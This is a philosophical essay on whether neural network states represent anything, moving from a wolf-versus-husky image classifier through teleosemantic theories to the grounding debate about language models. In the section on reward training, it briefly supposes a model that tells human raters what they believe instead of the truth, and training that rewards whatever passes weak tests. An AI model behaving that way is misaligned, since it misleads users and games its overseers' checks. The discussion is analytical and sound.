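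Engineers usually freeze a network's weights, meaning they stop changing them, before they put the network to use. On Dretske's theory the unit keeps its content, because recruitment is already over. But freezing creates a problem for his account of why a state represents a distant object and not the nearer signs of it. In 1986 he suggested that a creature represents the distant object if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, since no fixed list of signs would then cover them all. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, when the list is complete. Freezing completes the list for a network. A fixed set of pixel patterns then activates the unit, so the unit could represent "one of those patterns" instead of "wolf". Dretske could also count the signs that a creature might have learned, but Loewer was not sure that this would work.

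Ruth Millikan starts from the system that uses a state, which she calls the state's consumer. A frog's prey-catching system makes the tongue dart out whenever a certain visual state occurs. In the past this helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue went, so the state means there is frog food there, even if flying specks of all kinds produce the state. The state must have matched the presence of food often enough to explain why frogs still have the system, but it need not have been reliable.

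The wolf unit's consumer is the part of the network that turns the unit's activity into the output "wolf". During training, that output lowered the loss only when the photograph showed a wolf, so the unit represents wolves and is wrong about the husky. Millikan's theory handles this case more cleanly than Dretske's because the presence of a wolf, not of "wolf or snow", made the output correct.

Millikan's theory also gives the same verdict for a cruder unit that responds to snow alone. Its push towards "wolf" would still have helped only when a wolf was there, so it would still represent wolves, even though it couldn't distinguish a wolf from a snowman. Paul Pietroski made this kind of objection with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to look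 at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means "no snorf here". Yet the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag, and may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts the implication and replies that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise, a tortoise could hardly think of something as food, because it can't see that something is nutritious.

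Another difficulty is specific to networks. The loss rewards agreement with the labels, even mistaken ones, so the condition that explains the unit's success could be "an animal that the labellers call a wolf" rather than "wolf". When the labels are accurate, both conditions fit the same training examples, so training can't separate them.

A network with frozen weights still has the selection history that Millikan relies on. Some versions of teleosemantics count only recent selection, to explain why a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. A frozen network undergoes no further selection, so under a strict version of this rule, a unit in it would eventually lose its function. One proposed amendment lets a trait keep its function without new variation as long as the trait remains useful.

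Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that a state's content is the condition that explains how the system succeeds at its task. A system has a task, in his sense, if it robustly brings about some outcome and if natural selection, the system's own survival or learning from feedback has stabilised that behaviour. On this account, the wolf unit represents wolves in this task, because its correlation with wolves directly explains why pushing towards "wolf" usually gives the right answer. Its correlation with snow explains this only together with the further fact that people photograph wolves in snow.

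A network's task can change even if its weights are frozen. Suppose a ski company takes the frozen network, removes its last layer and trains a new one to find photographs containing snow. The company's feedback stabilises a new task, and the old unit's correlation with snow now explains success at it. The same activity in the same unit would then represent snow in the company's version and wolves in the original. We should expect this if content depends on use, though it will seem odd to anyone who thinks content belongs to the unit itself. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in the brain, where an area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects comes to handle written words.

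### Content from the future

Buckner defines a state's content as the property that the state would probably come to indicate better if error-correction learning revised it. His three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so no past ability of hers could make "kitty" mean cats alone. But children who make this mistake reliably learn to correct it, so on Buckner's view the word already expressed a thought about cats when she misused it.

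If the wolf network continued training with more snowy dogs and more wolves on bare ground, its errors could weaken the unit's response to snow. If the unit tracked wolves better as a result, then under Buckner's definition it represents wolves now. This outcome is uncertain because training reduces the error of the whole network, not of each unit separately. A second unit might learn to detect dogs in snow and cancel the first one's effect, so the first could come to track snow more closely. Under Buckner's definition, the first unit would then have represented snow all along.

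Buckner also excludes networks that learn from labels, because the person who labels the husky a dog already has the kind of content that a theory of content is supposed to explain. He requires a system that detects its own errors by comparing its predictions with what it observes next. Someone who mistakes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and can learn from their absence without being corrected by anyone else. A network trained to predict the next frame of wildlife videos would be a better candidate than our classifier. It might mistake the husky in the snow for a wolf, predict that other wolves will appear behind it, and detect the error when a man with a lead appears instead.

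Freezing a network's weights matters more in Buckner's theory than in any of the others. Frogs snap at small pellets as readily as at flies and, as Fodor put it, will go on doing so for ever. Because they never learn from the mistake, Buckner concludes that states like the frog's lack forward-looking content, though they may have simpler kinds. A frozen network doesn't learn from its mistakes either, and will classify the same image of a husky in snow as a wolf every time. So if an engineer stops training for the night and resumes in the morning, the unit strangely seems to lose its content and regain it without any weight changing. Buckner could say that a pause doesn't matter because the network would still learn if training resumed. But that is true of almost every frozen network, so he would have to say what distinguishes a pause from a permanent stop.

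His theory is attractive partly because it suggests experiments. Psychologists had long disagreed about whether some animals represent what others can see or only the direction of their gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to use a peephole to find and steal food that an experimenter had hidden. Later, when a raven was hiding its own food, the researchers opened a peephole and played recordings of another raven. The bird guarded its food as if it were being watched, though there was no gaze to follow. It had apparently come to treat the open peephole as another sign that it could be seen. A corresponding experiment on the wolf network would add a new cue, such as paw prints, and check whether further training made the unit respond to wolf prints or to whatever went with snow.

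| Theory | Likely content of the wolf unit | Is it wrong about the snowy husky? | Once the weights are frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, strict indication | Wolf or snow | No | Same content |
| Millikan | Wolf | Yes | Same content |
| Shea | Wolf, for the original task | Yes | Same content, but a new task can add another |
| Buckner, if the network detects its own errors | Probably wolf | Probably | No content of this kind |

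### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

According to the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea, a unit represents something only if some process has given it a function. The process need not be natural selection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it must not depend on anyone's intentions, because intentions are already about things, and how states come to be about things is what the theory has to explain.

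*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that training gives functions to settings of a network's weights, as natural selection gives functions to traits. Traits that increase fitness tend to persist, and so do weight settings that reduce the loss. A trait's function is what natural selection preserved it for, and a weight setting's function is its role in reducing the loss. The paper considers the objection that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes every weight in a direction that lowers the loss. It replies that this difference doesn't matter for teleosemantics, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

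A more serious objection is that selection requires variation, and gradient descent adjusts only one network. Dark moths replace pale ones only if both kinds exist and the dark ones leave more offspring. If gradient descent raises the unit's connection to "wolf" from 0.30 to 0.32, it doesn't select that network over another with a connection of 0.28, because there is no other network. Goldstein and Levinstein's reply about randomness doesn't answer this objection.

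One of at least two possible answers is to use a looser notion of selection, which Justin Garson has argued for, in which some things only need to last longer than others, without leaving copies. He had in mind connections between neurons, some of which survive while others disappear. Training that shrinks all of a network's weights fits this fairly well, since a connection that does nothing to reduce the loss fades away. Ordinary gradient descent fits it less well, because it mostly alters connections instead of keeping some and losing others.

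The other answer still defines function by what explains a thing's presence, but it doesn't require selection among rivals. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z. The unit's connection to "wolf" is as strong as it is because it lowered the loss earlier in training. The gradient also provides a comparison of sorts, between the present weights and slightly different ones that were never built. But Wright's definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current flow, but that isn't its function. Wright later added that the effect must be some kind of virtue, which in biology means being adaptive. In a network the obvious virtue is a lower loss, and an engineer decided what the loss would measure.

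That decision reintroduces intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her credit. The bank explains that engineers trained SmartCredit to match scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier customers. With different training data, the same program could have estimated people's political views or favourite films. The number's meaning seems to come at least partly from the assessors, much as a map's meaning comes from its maker.

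The case for borrowed meaning is weaker for units inside the network than for its output. The engineers intended the output to mean "wolf", but nobody intended a unit that responds to wolves and snow. That unit developed without further guidance once the engineers had fixed the labels and the loss. Similarly, dog breeders chose which dogs to mate because they wanted good herders, but it would be strange to conclude that a collie sees sheep only because of what the breeders had in mind.

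Even if gradient descent does provide functions, they may not be specific enough. Training selected every useful weight for lowering the loss, so that function doesn't distinguish the wolf unit from any other. Goldstein and Levinstein also assign functions to weights but content to activations. To connect the two, we would have to say that the weights' function is to produce this activity in response to some particular thing. The heart's thumping sound is a side effect of pumping, but the unit's response to snow is harder to classify. It helped produce the right answer in 90 photographs and contributed to a wrong one in ten, so it was neither quite the unit's function nor a mere by-product. Treating training as selection explains how a unit could malfunction, but whether this unit malfunctions when it responds to the husky photograph depends on which of the theories above we combine with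 that account.

### The same weights by chance

If content depends on history, two identical things can differ in what they represent. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and rearranging its molecules into an exact replica of him. The replica, known as Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson would but has no past.

Suppose a program fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the wolf network's trained weights exactly. Both networks have the wolf unit and output "wolf" for the snowy husky, and no probe or intervention could reveal a difference between them. According to Dretske and Millikan, the unit represents something in the trained network but nothing in its random twin. On Shea's theory, the twin also lacks content at first, but feedback or continued survival could soon begin to stabilise what it does.

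(An ordinary copy is a different matter. When an engineer copies the trained file to another computer, the copy has the weights it has because training produced them, just as a young frog's eyes owe their structure to selection among its ancestors.)

Buckner's theory seems to treat the two networks alike. With the same method for detecting errors and the same future photographs, they would learn the same things, so their states should have the same content from the start. But his definition refers to "properly functioning" error correction. If functioning properly means doing what earlier systems were selected for, content again depends on history, and the twin's states have no content.

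Many people regard Swampman as a refutation of historical theories. If the twin does everything that the trained network does, the content that only one of them has appears to explain nothing. Defenders can answer that the content explains why the trained network sorts wolves well, even if it isn't needed to explain the next output. The network's unit responded to wolves in training, and the training strengthened the connection, whereas the twin sorts them equally well by luck. Defenders can also deny that intuitions about such cases are strong evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares teleosemantics to a theory of what water is, which we aren't qualified to judge just because we can recognise water in everyday life.

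The main practical lesson of the example is that, if the historical theories are right, researchers cannot establish what a network's states represent from its weights and activations alone. They must also know how the network was trained.

### Conditions that leave history out

Many researchers would rather have a definition that they can test on the network in front of them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

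1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways that relate to the feature, so that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink that was available at the printer's. Someone who finds their way with the map exploits only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. If its owner could only use it to soak up spilled milk, it wouldn't meet the second condition for the streets either.

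Yetman presents the four conditions as sufficient but doesn't claim that they are necessary. None of them concerns a network's past, so the chance network meets them if the trained one does. But the wolf unit seems to meet them for three features: wolves, snow, and the presence of either. Its activity carries information about all three. If researchers switched it off, the network would give fewer "wolf" outputs for every kind of photograph that activates it. The network's behaviour is related to all three features and persists when the image changes slightly. The conditions make it reasonable to say that the unit represents something, but they don't determine what, so they don't solve the disjunction problem. Yetman aims to establish whether language models have representations at all, and takes no position on what those representations are of.

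Yetman also leaves out a condition that many philosophers insist on. Jacqueline Harding's 2023 proposal, which is otherwise similar, requires that a state be capable of misrepresenting, partly because she thinks misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman answers that someone can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost.

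These examples show that error and failure can each occur without the other. But the first example depends on the map being wrong about the side streets, so it hardly shows representation without the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding's condition could survive in a weaker form that requires only that the state could be wrong, whether or not the error would cause a failure.

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of representation, and what counts as an error differs between them. If a state only has to carry information, it may respond to wolves or to snow, and neither response is an error. Adding a goal makes errors possible. The unit's response to the husky is an error if the goal is to find wolves, but not if the goal is to pick pictures for a winter calendar. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness alone can't determine which goal is the right one.

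Looking at how the later layers actually use the unit suggests another possible explanation for the error. The unit's activity may be an accurate sign of "wolf or snow" that the later layers wrongly treat as a sign of a wolf. Similarly, when a person wears prism glasses, the visual system preserves the information about where the cup is, but the reaching system applies it wrongly. Interventions on the unit would have the same results whether the unit misrepresented the husky or the later layers misused an accurate signal. Neuroscientists have faced this problem with the frog for decades. They know which part of its brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap of the tongue, but they still disagree about what the response represents.

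### Doing without representation

Some philosophers conclude from disputes like these that we should stop looking for content. William Ramsey complains that researchers now call almost any state between a network's input and its output a representation. The representational theory of mind, he writes, is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which would be true of any machine. An anti-representationalist can explain the wolf network completely without mentioning representation. The pixels, multiplied by the weights, activated the unit, which raised the output. The unit responds to both wolves and snow because the two appeared together in training. Saying that the unit represents wolves seems to add nothing to this explanation, and it leads to disputes about how to describe the unit's response to huskies.

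Researchers in a related tradition point to systems that cope with their surroundings without representing them internally. The governor of a steam engine has weights on spinning arms, which rise as the engine speeds up and gradually close the steam valve. It controls the speed very well, and an engineer can explain how in terms of forces, without treating the angle of the arms as a representation of speed. If much of animal behaviour works like this, continuous adjustment may explain much of what psychologists have attributed to representations.

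Shea replies that purely neural explanations would be seriously impoverished. They might identify every cause of a movement and still not explain why that pattern of activity leads to behaviour that suits the environment. He argues that explaining this requires knowing what the activity is about. Yetman makes a similar point about a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. A description of its nerves and muscles would be different each time, but one that attributes to it a goal and a sense of where things are would cover every attempt.

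This reply works well against someone who wants to describe only neurons or pixels, but less well against someone who allows talk of correlation. The description "the unit responds to wolves and snow" already covers thousands of different photographs, and we can use it to predict the mistake about the husky. To justify the word "representation", its defender has to find something that the correlation doesn't explain. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, that would be the difference between working and failing to work, which a bare correlation doesn't contain. An anti-representationalist may accept that difference but attribute it to the engineers' purposes.

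Sceptics about language models propose a more specific alternative, that a network works like a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and their outputs. Yetman objects that such a table can't handle anything new. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, but Othello-GPT made legal moves in a set of games that its training data had left out.

A sceptic could still argue that networks use approximate look-up, treating a new input like the stored ones it most resembles. Yetman describes a translation program that has no stored translation for the word "kitty". The program matches it to "kitten" because the two words share pairs of letters, and gives the same French translation, *chaton*. Yetman argues that to do this, the program must compare the new word with stored representations of features, so approximate look-up itself uses representations. This answers the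 claim that networks only retrieve what they have memorised, but it doesn't answer Ramsey's complaint, because a pair of letters in a matching program is the kind of thing he thinks people are too quick to call a representation.

The case for representation is stronger when a system deals with something that its input doesn't contain. Baker and colleagues cite the idea of "representation-hungry" abilities, such as planning a route through a maze or thinking about an absent object, which are hard to explain as responses to present stimuli. The wolf unit is a weaker case because the wolf or the snow is in the photograph, so an anti-representationalist can explain the unit almost as well by saying that it responds to what is there. The board in Othello-GPT is a better candidate, because the network's input doesn't show where the discs are.

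## Are the internal states of a text-trained model about the world or only about text?

The wolf network received photographs of wolves, but a language model trained only on text receives only tokens. Its internal state at the word "wolf" may therefore be about wolves, or only about how people use the word. Philosophers argued over a similar question decades before language models existed.

### The dictionary and the octopus

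Early AI programs mostly moved symbols around according to rules. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, could obey a typed instruction to pick up a big red block. But the block existed only in a simulated world, and Winograd had decided in advance what "red" and "block" would refer to there. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in such a program could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who looks up one string of characters and finds only more characters, never the things they refer to.

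Harnad thought that connecting symbols to the senses would solve the problem, and that neural networks could help make the connection. Not every word would need to be connected directly. He later estimated that someone who could already recognise the things that about 1,000 words stand for could learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the same worry about language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never connected any signal with a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only because the castaways read meaning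 into them.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, but language models now often give sensible answers to such questions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) therefore suppose that the castaways never notice the switch. If the octopus's messages could be meaningless even then, good answers alone can't show that a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this modern version of the symbol grounding problem the vector grounding problem, because a language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, instead of handling it as a symbol.

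They think some language models can solve it, but they don't claim that these models understand anything or are conscious. They point out that neurons in the visual cortex may represent edges even though the neurons know nothing about edges.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
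|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | "Football" and the feeling of kicking a ball |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor", "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what one of them said | Asking which dog the other person means |
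| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A medical program that looks up a symptom in its database |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it refers to, matters here. Relational grounding connects words only to other words, which leaves the learner like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Linking a word to a database entry isn't enough either, because the entry also needs a connection to the world. Conversation can help two people settle on the same dog, but only if they can already think or talk about dogs.

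Sensorimotor grounding is the hardest to dismiss, because it was Harnad's own solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it connects one representation to another, and that we still need to explain what makes a mental image of a dog about a dog, just as we do for the word. They imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that many people saw, heard, felt and did over their lifetimes, learning to predict each moment from the previous ones. It would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, but like a language model, it would still be predicting the next item in a sequence produced by other people's lives.

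The objection that a brain also receives only signals supports their point, because if richer signals were enough, the recording network would have everything a person has. Whatever the network lacks must depend on something other than the signals, such as what its states are for or how they came about.

### A chain of witnesses

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantic theories. A state must carry information about something in the world through some causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. This selection history allows the state to be wrong.

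The causal chain from the world to a language model runs through people. Someone sees a wolf and writes about it, and the text goes into the training data. Information can survive such a chain, though each link may lose some. The friend who misread a fair coin one time in ten conveyed 0.53 bits about it. If a second person writes down the friend's call and also makes a mistake one time in ten, the written record carries only 0.32 bits. But if three friends watch the same toss and make their mistakes independently, the majority answer carries about 0.82 bits. A model trained on many people's accounts may therefore have better information than any one of them provided.

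People depend on such chains too. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet our thoughts are still about uranium itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is in a similar position, as one more link in the chain. They say its states' dependence on people explains how those states came to have content, and doesn't show that the content exists only in the reader's interpretation.

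The comparison is limited because someone who reads about uranium has already seen and handled metal, so they can connect the new word to things they have encountered. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world makes it substantially different from the biological case, but they reply that causal links don't have to be direct to count.

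### The world's imprint on text

Text also carries information in its patterns. The words "fire" and "smoke" often occur together because fires produce smoke. The order of words can follow the order of events, as in Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici" (I came, I saw, I conquered). Coelho Mollo and Millière describe such patterns as an imprint that the world has left on language. They suggest that a model that learns the patterns will learn something of the structure in the world that produced them, at least in some areas.

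Text reflects the world unevenly because people write about what seems worth mentioning. "Black sheep" is a common phrase, but few people bother to write that a sheep is white, so anyone who estimated the colours of sheep by counting phrases would greatly overestimate how many are black. A good model can partly correct for this using other sentences, such as descriptions of farms, but it also has to learn what people leave out.

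There is evidence that models learn some of the world's structure from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study in which Liétard and others trained probes on language models' states for the names of places. The probes predicted the places' coordinates, and whether two countries shared a border, better than chance. In a 2022 study, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour names with their codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light. The model could then give roughly the right codes for other colours. It could also learn directions in a small grid of text characters from a few examples, even after the researchers rotated the grid.

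However, a state isn't about something just because their structures match. As with the English and Italian family trees, two networks could develop the same pattern of states from facts about different people, so something other than the match has to determine which people the states are about.

The same problem arises within a single domain. If texts recorded only which compass directions are opposite and which are at right angles, eight ways of assigning the four words to the four directions would fit the texts. Adding that the sun rises in the east would help only a reader who could already connect "sun" with the sun. More text rules out more assignments, and the real world is irregular enough that few wrong ones may remain. But a set of numbers can always have the same structure as a set of places, so structure alone can't determine that a model's internal state is about the places rather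 than the numbers.

The experiments fit this criticism well. Patel and Pavlick had to give the model examples that connected some of its words to codes or grid positions before it could work out others. Liétard and colleagues trained their probes on known coordinates. In both cases, much of the structure came from the model, but people had to provide the points that tied it to particular things. This resembles Harnad's estimate that a small number of grounded words would be enough to ground a dictionary.

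The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is agreement between language models and vision models, which leaves the same gap. Coelho Mollo and Millière can partly fill it by appealing to the causal chain, because each network's training facts came from only one of the two families. They still need the selection history to explain how a state with that origin could be wrong.

### Rewarding accurate answers

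A language model's obvious task is to predict the next token, and success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function, and distinguish it from the ultimate functions that predicting tokens may serve, such as giving a correct answer. In their view, the clearest case of an ultimate function that concerns the world comes from the training that follows next-token pretraining.

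In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by norms such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If the norms include factual accuracy, an answer giving the boiling point of water meets them only if water boils at the stated temperature. Internal states that carry the right information help to earn the reward, so training preserves or strengthens them. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives those states the function of carrying that information, and the model misrepresents the world when they fail to carry it.

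A model that often makes things up could still have states whose function is to track facts, as long as training selected them for doing so. Millikan's theory likewise doesn't require the frog's visual system to be reliable.

Human raters reward answers that seem true to them. Suppose they know the right answer to 950 of 1,000 questions and hold popular misconceptions about the other 50, such as the belief that bats are blind. Training can't distinguish a model that always tells the truth from one that always tells raters what they believe on the 950 questions, because both satisfy the raters. On the other 50, it rewards the misconceptions. The reward model adds another step, because the language model's score depends on a network's estimate of what raters would prefer.

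Shea's theory of content, on which Coelho Mollo and Millière draw, makes this objection harder to answer. A state that tracks what raters believe explains the reward directly, whereas one that tracks the facts explains it only given that raters are usually right. The same reasoning supported the view that the wolf unit represents wolves rather than snow.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that facts can shape raters' beliefs. A rater who looks up the boiling point approves of the answer because it is correct, and better checking narrows the gap between truth and approval. They could also point out that raters' opinions are part of the world, so a state that tracked them would be about more than text. That would answer the octopus argument, but the result would be disappointing because the model's states would be about people's opinions of uranium instead of uranium.

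### Answers that a program can check

Some recent training doesn't use a rater. A model might be asked for a solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and a program checks its answer by substitution. If the answer is 2, the left side is 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, so the model earns the reward whatever anyone believes about the equation. When the model writes software, another program can run it on a set of tests. The reward then depends on physical facts about a computer, such as whether the software crashes.

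This supports the argument better but applies to fewer subjects. Checks of this kind mostly concern numbers and programs, so they can't give a state the function of tracking wolves. The checks can also be inadequate. If the tests for a sorting program include only lists of three items, training rewards any program that sorts three items, and the relevant state may track what passes the tests. When the checker compares an answer with a stored one, the stored answer can also be wrong. An engineer could extend the method by rewarding accurate forecasts of tomorrow's weather once the weather is known, which would connect the reward to rain in the same way as the labels in the rain network.

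Rewards carry few bits, so human ratings and automatic checks are unlikely to build detailed internal states from nothing. They probably work mostly by strengthening the use of states that prediction has already produced. For Dretske, recruiting existing states in this way would be enough for grounding, but the case for grounding through fine-tuning then depends on which states prediction has produced.

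### Is prediction enough by itself?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes give states a function that concerns the world. Descriptions usually far outnumber the situations they describe. If a lost key might be in any of 12 places, and each possibility can be described in 10,000 ways, there are 120,000 descriptions. A network could memorise what follows each one, but it would need far less storage if it worked out where the key is and predicted from that. Training to predict therefore favours states that track the situation.

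They also cite the information bottleneck theory. It is weak support for a claim about ordinary networks, but the argument only requires that a network's storage be limited.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal states encode the board position. When researchers edit those states, the model's moves change. They think training selected the states because they tracked the board, so a state that puts a disc on the wrong square misrepresents the game. They accept that games are special because fixed rules determine which moves are legal, and they expect the same result only in restricted domains.

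More importantly, games may also be special because the positions follow from the moves and the rules. A program generated the random games, so there was never a physical board for the network's states to be about. A critic could say that Othello-GPT tracks a complicated property of the text it received. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the position is still different from the list of moves, as a sum is different from the digits on a page. But the Othello case doesn't extend easily to wolves, because a complete list of moves fixes where every disc is, while a sentence about where a wolf slept last night may be false.

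A prompt might also give a model's internal states a function for a short time. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 colour names paired with codes, the examples set a standard for judging whether the next answer was correct. Some researchers have found that processing such examples can work like a few steps of gradient descent, although no weights change. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the states involved could temporarily have the function of tracking colours. This uses the idea of selection very loosely, because nothing in the model persists as a result of getting the new colour right.

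### Is there a ground truth in text?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a more sweeping objection in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that training on text teaches a model what a person would say, not what will happen. By contrast, an agent that acts in the world sees the results of its actions and can be surprised by them. In reinforcement learning, the right action is whatever brings reward, but Sutton saw no right thing to say in next-token prediction, because the model has no goal that its words could serve. He therefore doubted that such training even provides useful prior knowledge for later learning, because knowledge has to be true of something.

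The next token is arguably a ground truth, because the model's prediction can be wrong about it. Sutton would say that this is only a fact about text. But suppose someone keeps a diary of the colour of the sky each evening and the weather the next day. A model that has read "red sky" predicts "dry" or "rain", and its loss depends on which word comes next. If the diarist is accurate, that word depends on the weather. The model has the same objective as the rain network, except that the label is a word instead of a 0 or 1. So if the rain network has a ground truth, a model trained on this diary has one too.

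The diary can also record what happened after someone acted, such as watering the beans every day for a month. But the model doesn't choose the experiment and can't run another one if the diary leaves the result unclear. Part of Sutton's objection still holds, because the model also has no way to check whether the diarist is right. If the diary describes a wet day as dry, training rewards the model for predicting "dry", while a farmer who relied on the diary would find the hay wet.

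Reward is also a limited source of truth. A program that loses a game learns that something went wrong, but not necessarily what. When reward comes from human ratings, it reflects people's beliefs, just as text does. Sutton's contrast is strongest for an agent whose rewards depend on the consequences of its own actions. Many language models now receive some training of that kind after learning from text, and their rapid gains from it are evidence that text had given them useful prior knowledge after all.

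### Meaning from public language

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* shifts the question from a model's internal states to its words. Grindrod (2024) considers Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument and concludes that it isn't plausible to treat language models as sources of mental content. But he thinks we shouldn't infer from this that their sentences are meaningless. A theory of how thoughts get their meaning doesn't necessarily explain how words get theirs, and words can depend for their meaning on an existing language.

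Grindrod applies two theories of this kind. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers know the person named and supply new information about them, while consumers pick up the name from others and can use it to refer to someone they have never met. Grindrod argues that a language model can use names meaningfully but can't be a producer. When it writes about Marie Curie, the name refers to Curie because of the practice the model's text belongs to, even if no state inside the model refers to her.

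The other theory is Millikan's account of language, which explains a word's meaning by what its past uses did for speakers and hearers. People kept using "uranium" because it helped them share information about uranium, and a model's use of the word descends from theirs. Hilary Putnam gave the example of an ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand. The ant, by contrast, would have written nothing, because its line doesn't descend from anyone's words.

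A parrot is a harder case for Grindrod's view, because its "hello" also comes from human speech. To distinguish the model from a parrot, a defender of the view needs to appeal to something else, such as the model's ability to choose words that fit a new conversation. Grindrod rejects the argument that a model must be insensitive to meaning because it is trained only to predict words. The vectors from such training are useful for many tasks that depend on meaning, including translation and telling apart two people with the same name.

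*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the opposite view, that language models' words have no meaning. It argues that one expression can have many interpretations, that a speaker's intentions are needed to settle which is correct, and that language models lack the required intentions. Grindrod's appeal to public language weakens this argument, because a shared practice can fix what a name refers to without much help from the speaker. The appeal works less well for "I'll meet you at the bank", where the practice allows "bank" to mean either a riverside or a building. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, rejects the starting point of the dispute and concludes that the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to language models.

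Grindrod's account applies to a model's words, so even if it is right, the model's internal states could still carry information only about text. In the same way, a sentence in a printed book can be about uranium without anything in the printing press being about it.

### Going round the problem

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models don't solve the symbol grounding problem but avoid it by using content that people have already grounded. They describe two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On one route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. People also have a direct connection to the world through experience, which the model's route lacks.

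Their standard of success compares the claims that come out of the two routes. For a question h,

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

means that every claim a person would take from the model's answer is also one that a suitably idealised person could take from the reliable texts. A claim that fails this test counts as a hallucination. Suppose the texts support the claims that a lake is deep and that it is cold. If the model answers that the lake is cold, it passes. If it adds that the lake contains pike, it fails, even if the lake happens to be full of them. And if the texts all give the same wrong depth, a model that repeats it passes.

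This standard helps in deciding when to trust a model as a source of human knowledge, but it is less useful for deciding whether the model's states have content. Floridi and colleagues treat human interpretation as the last step in the model's route, so they describe what a user can get from the model and leave out how its internal states work. The model's lack of experience doesn't settle the question either, because people who have only read about uranium can still think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that models rely on human contact with the world, but disagree with Floridi and colleagues about whether content acquired this way can become the model's own.

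### A cat and a mouse

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. On his view, grounding begins with organisms, not words. A cat following a mouse tracks its position and speed with its whole body, without language. A child who has stroked and chased cats is connected to them in this way before she learns the word "cat". The word then becomes coordinated with her experience, and he holds that reference consists in this coordination.

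Cojocariu distinguishes using a word to label something one has encountered from using it in relation to other words. A child can shout "dog!" at a dog before she can say that dogs are animals that bark. A language model becomes very good at relating "dog" to "bark" and "animal", but it never has the encounters with dogs that the child had first. He thinks more text can't supply them.

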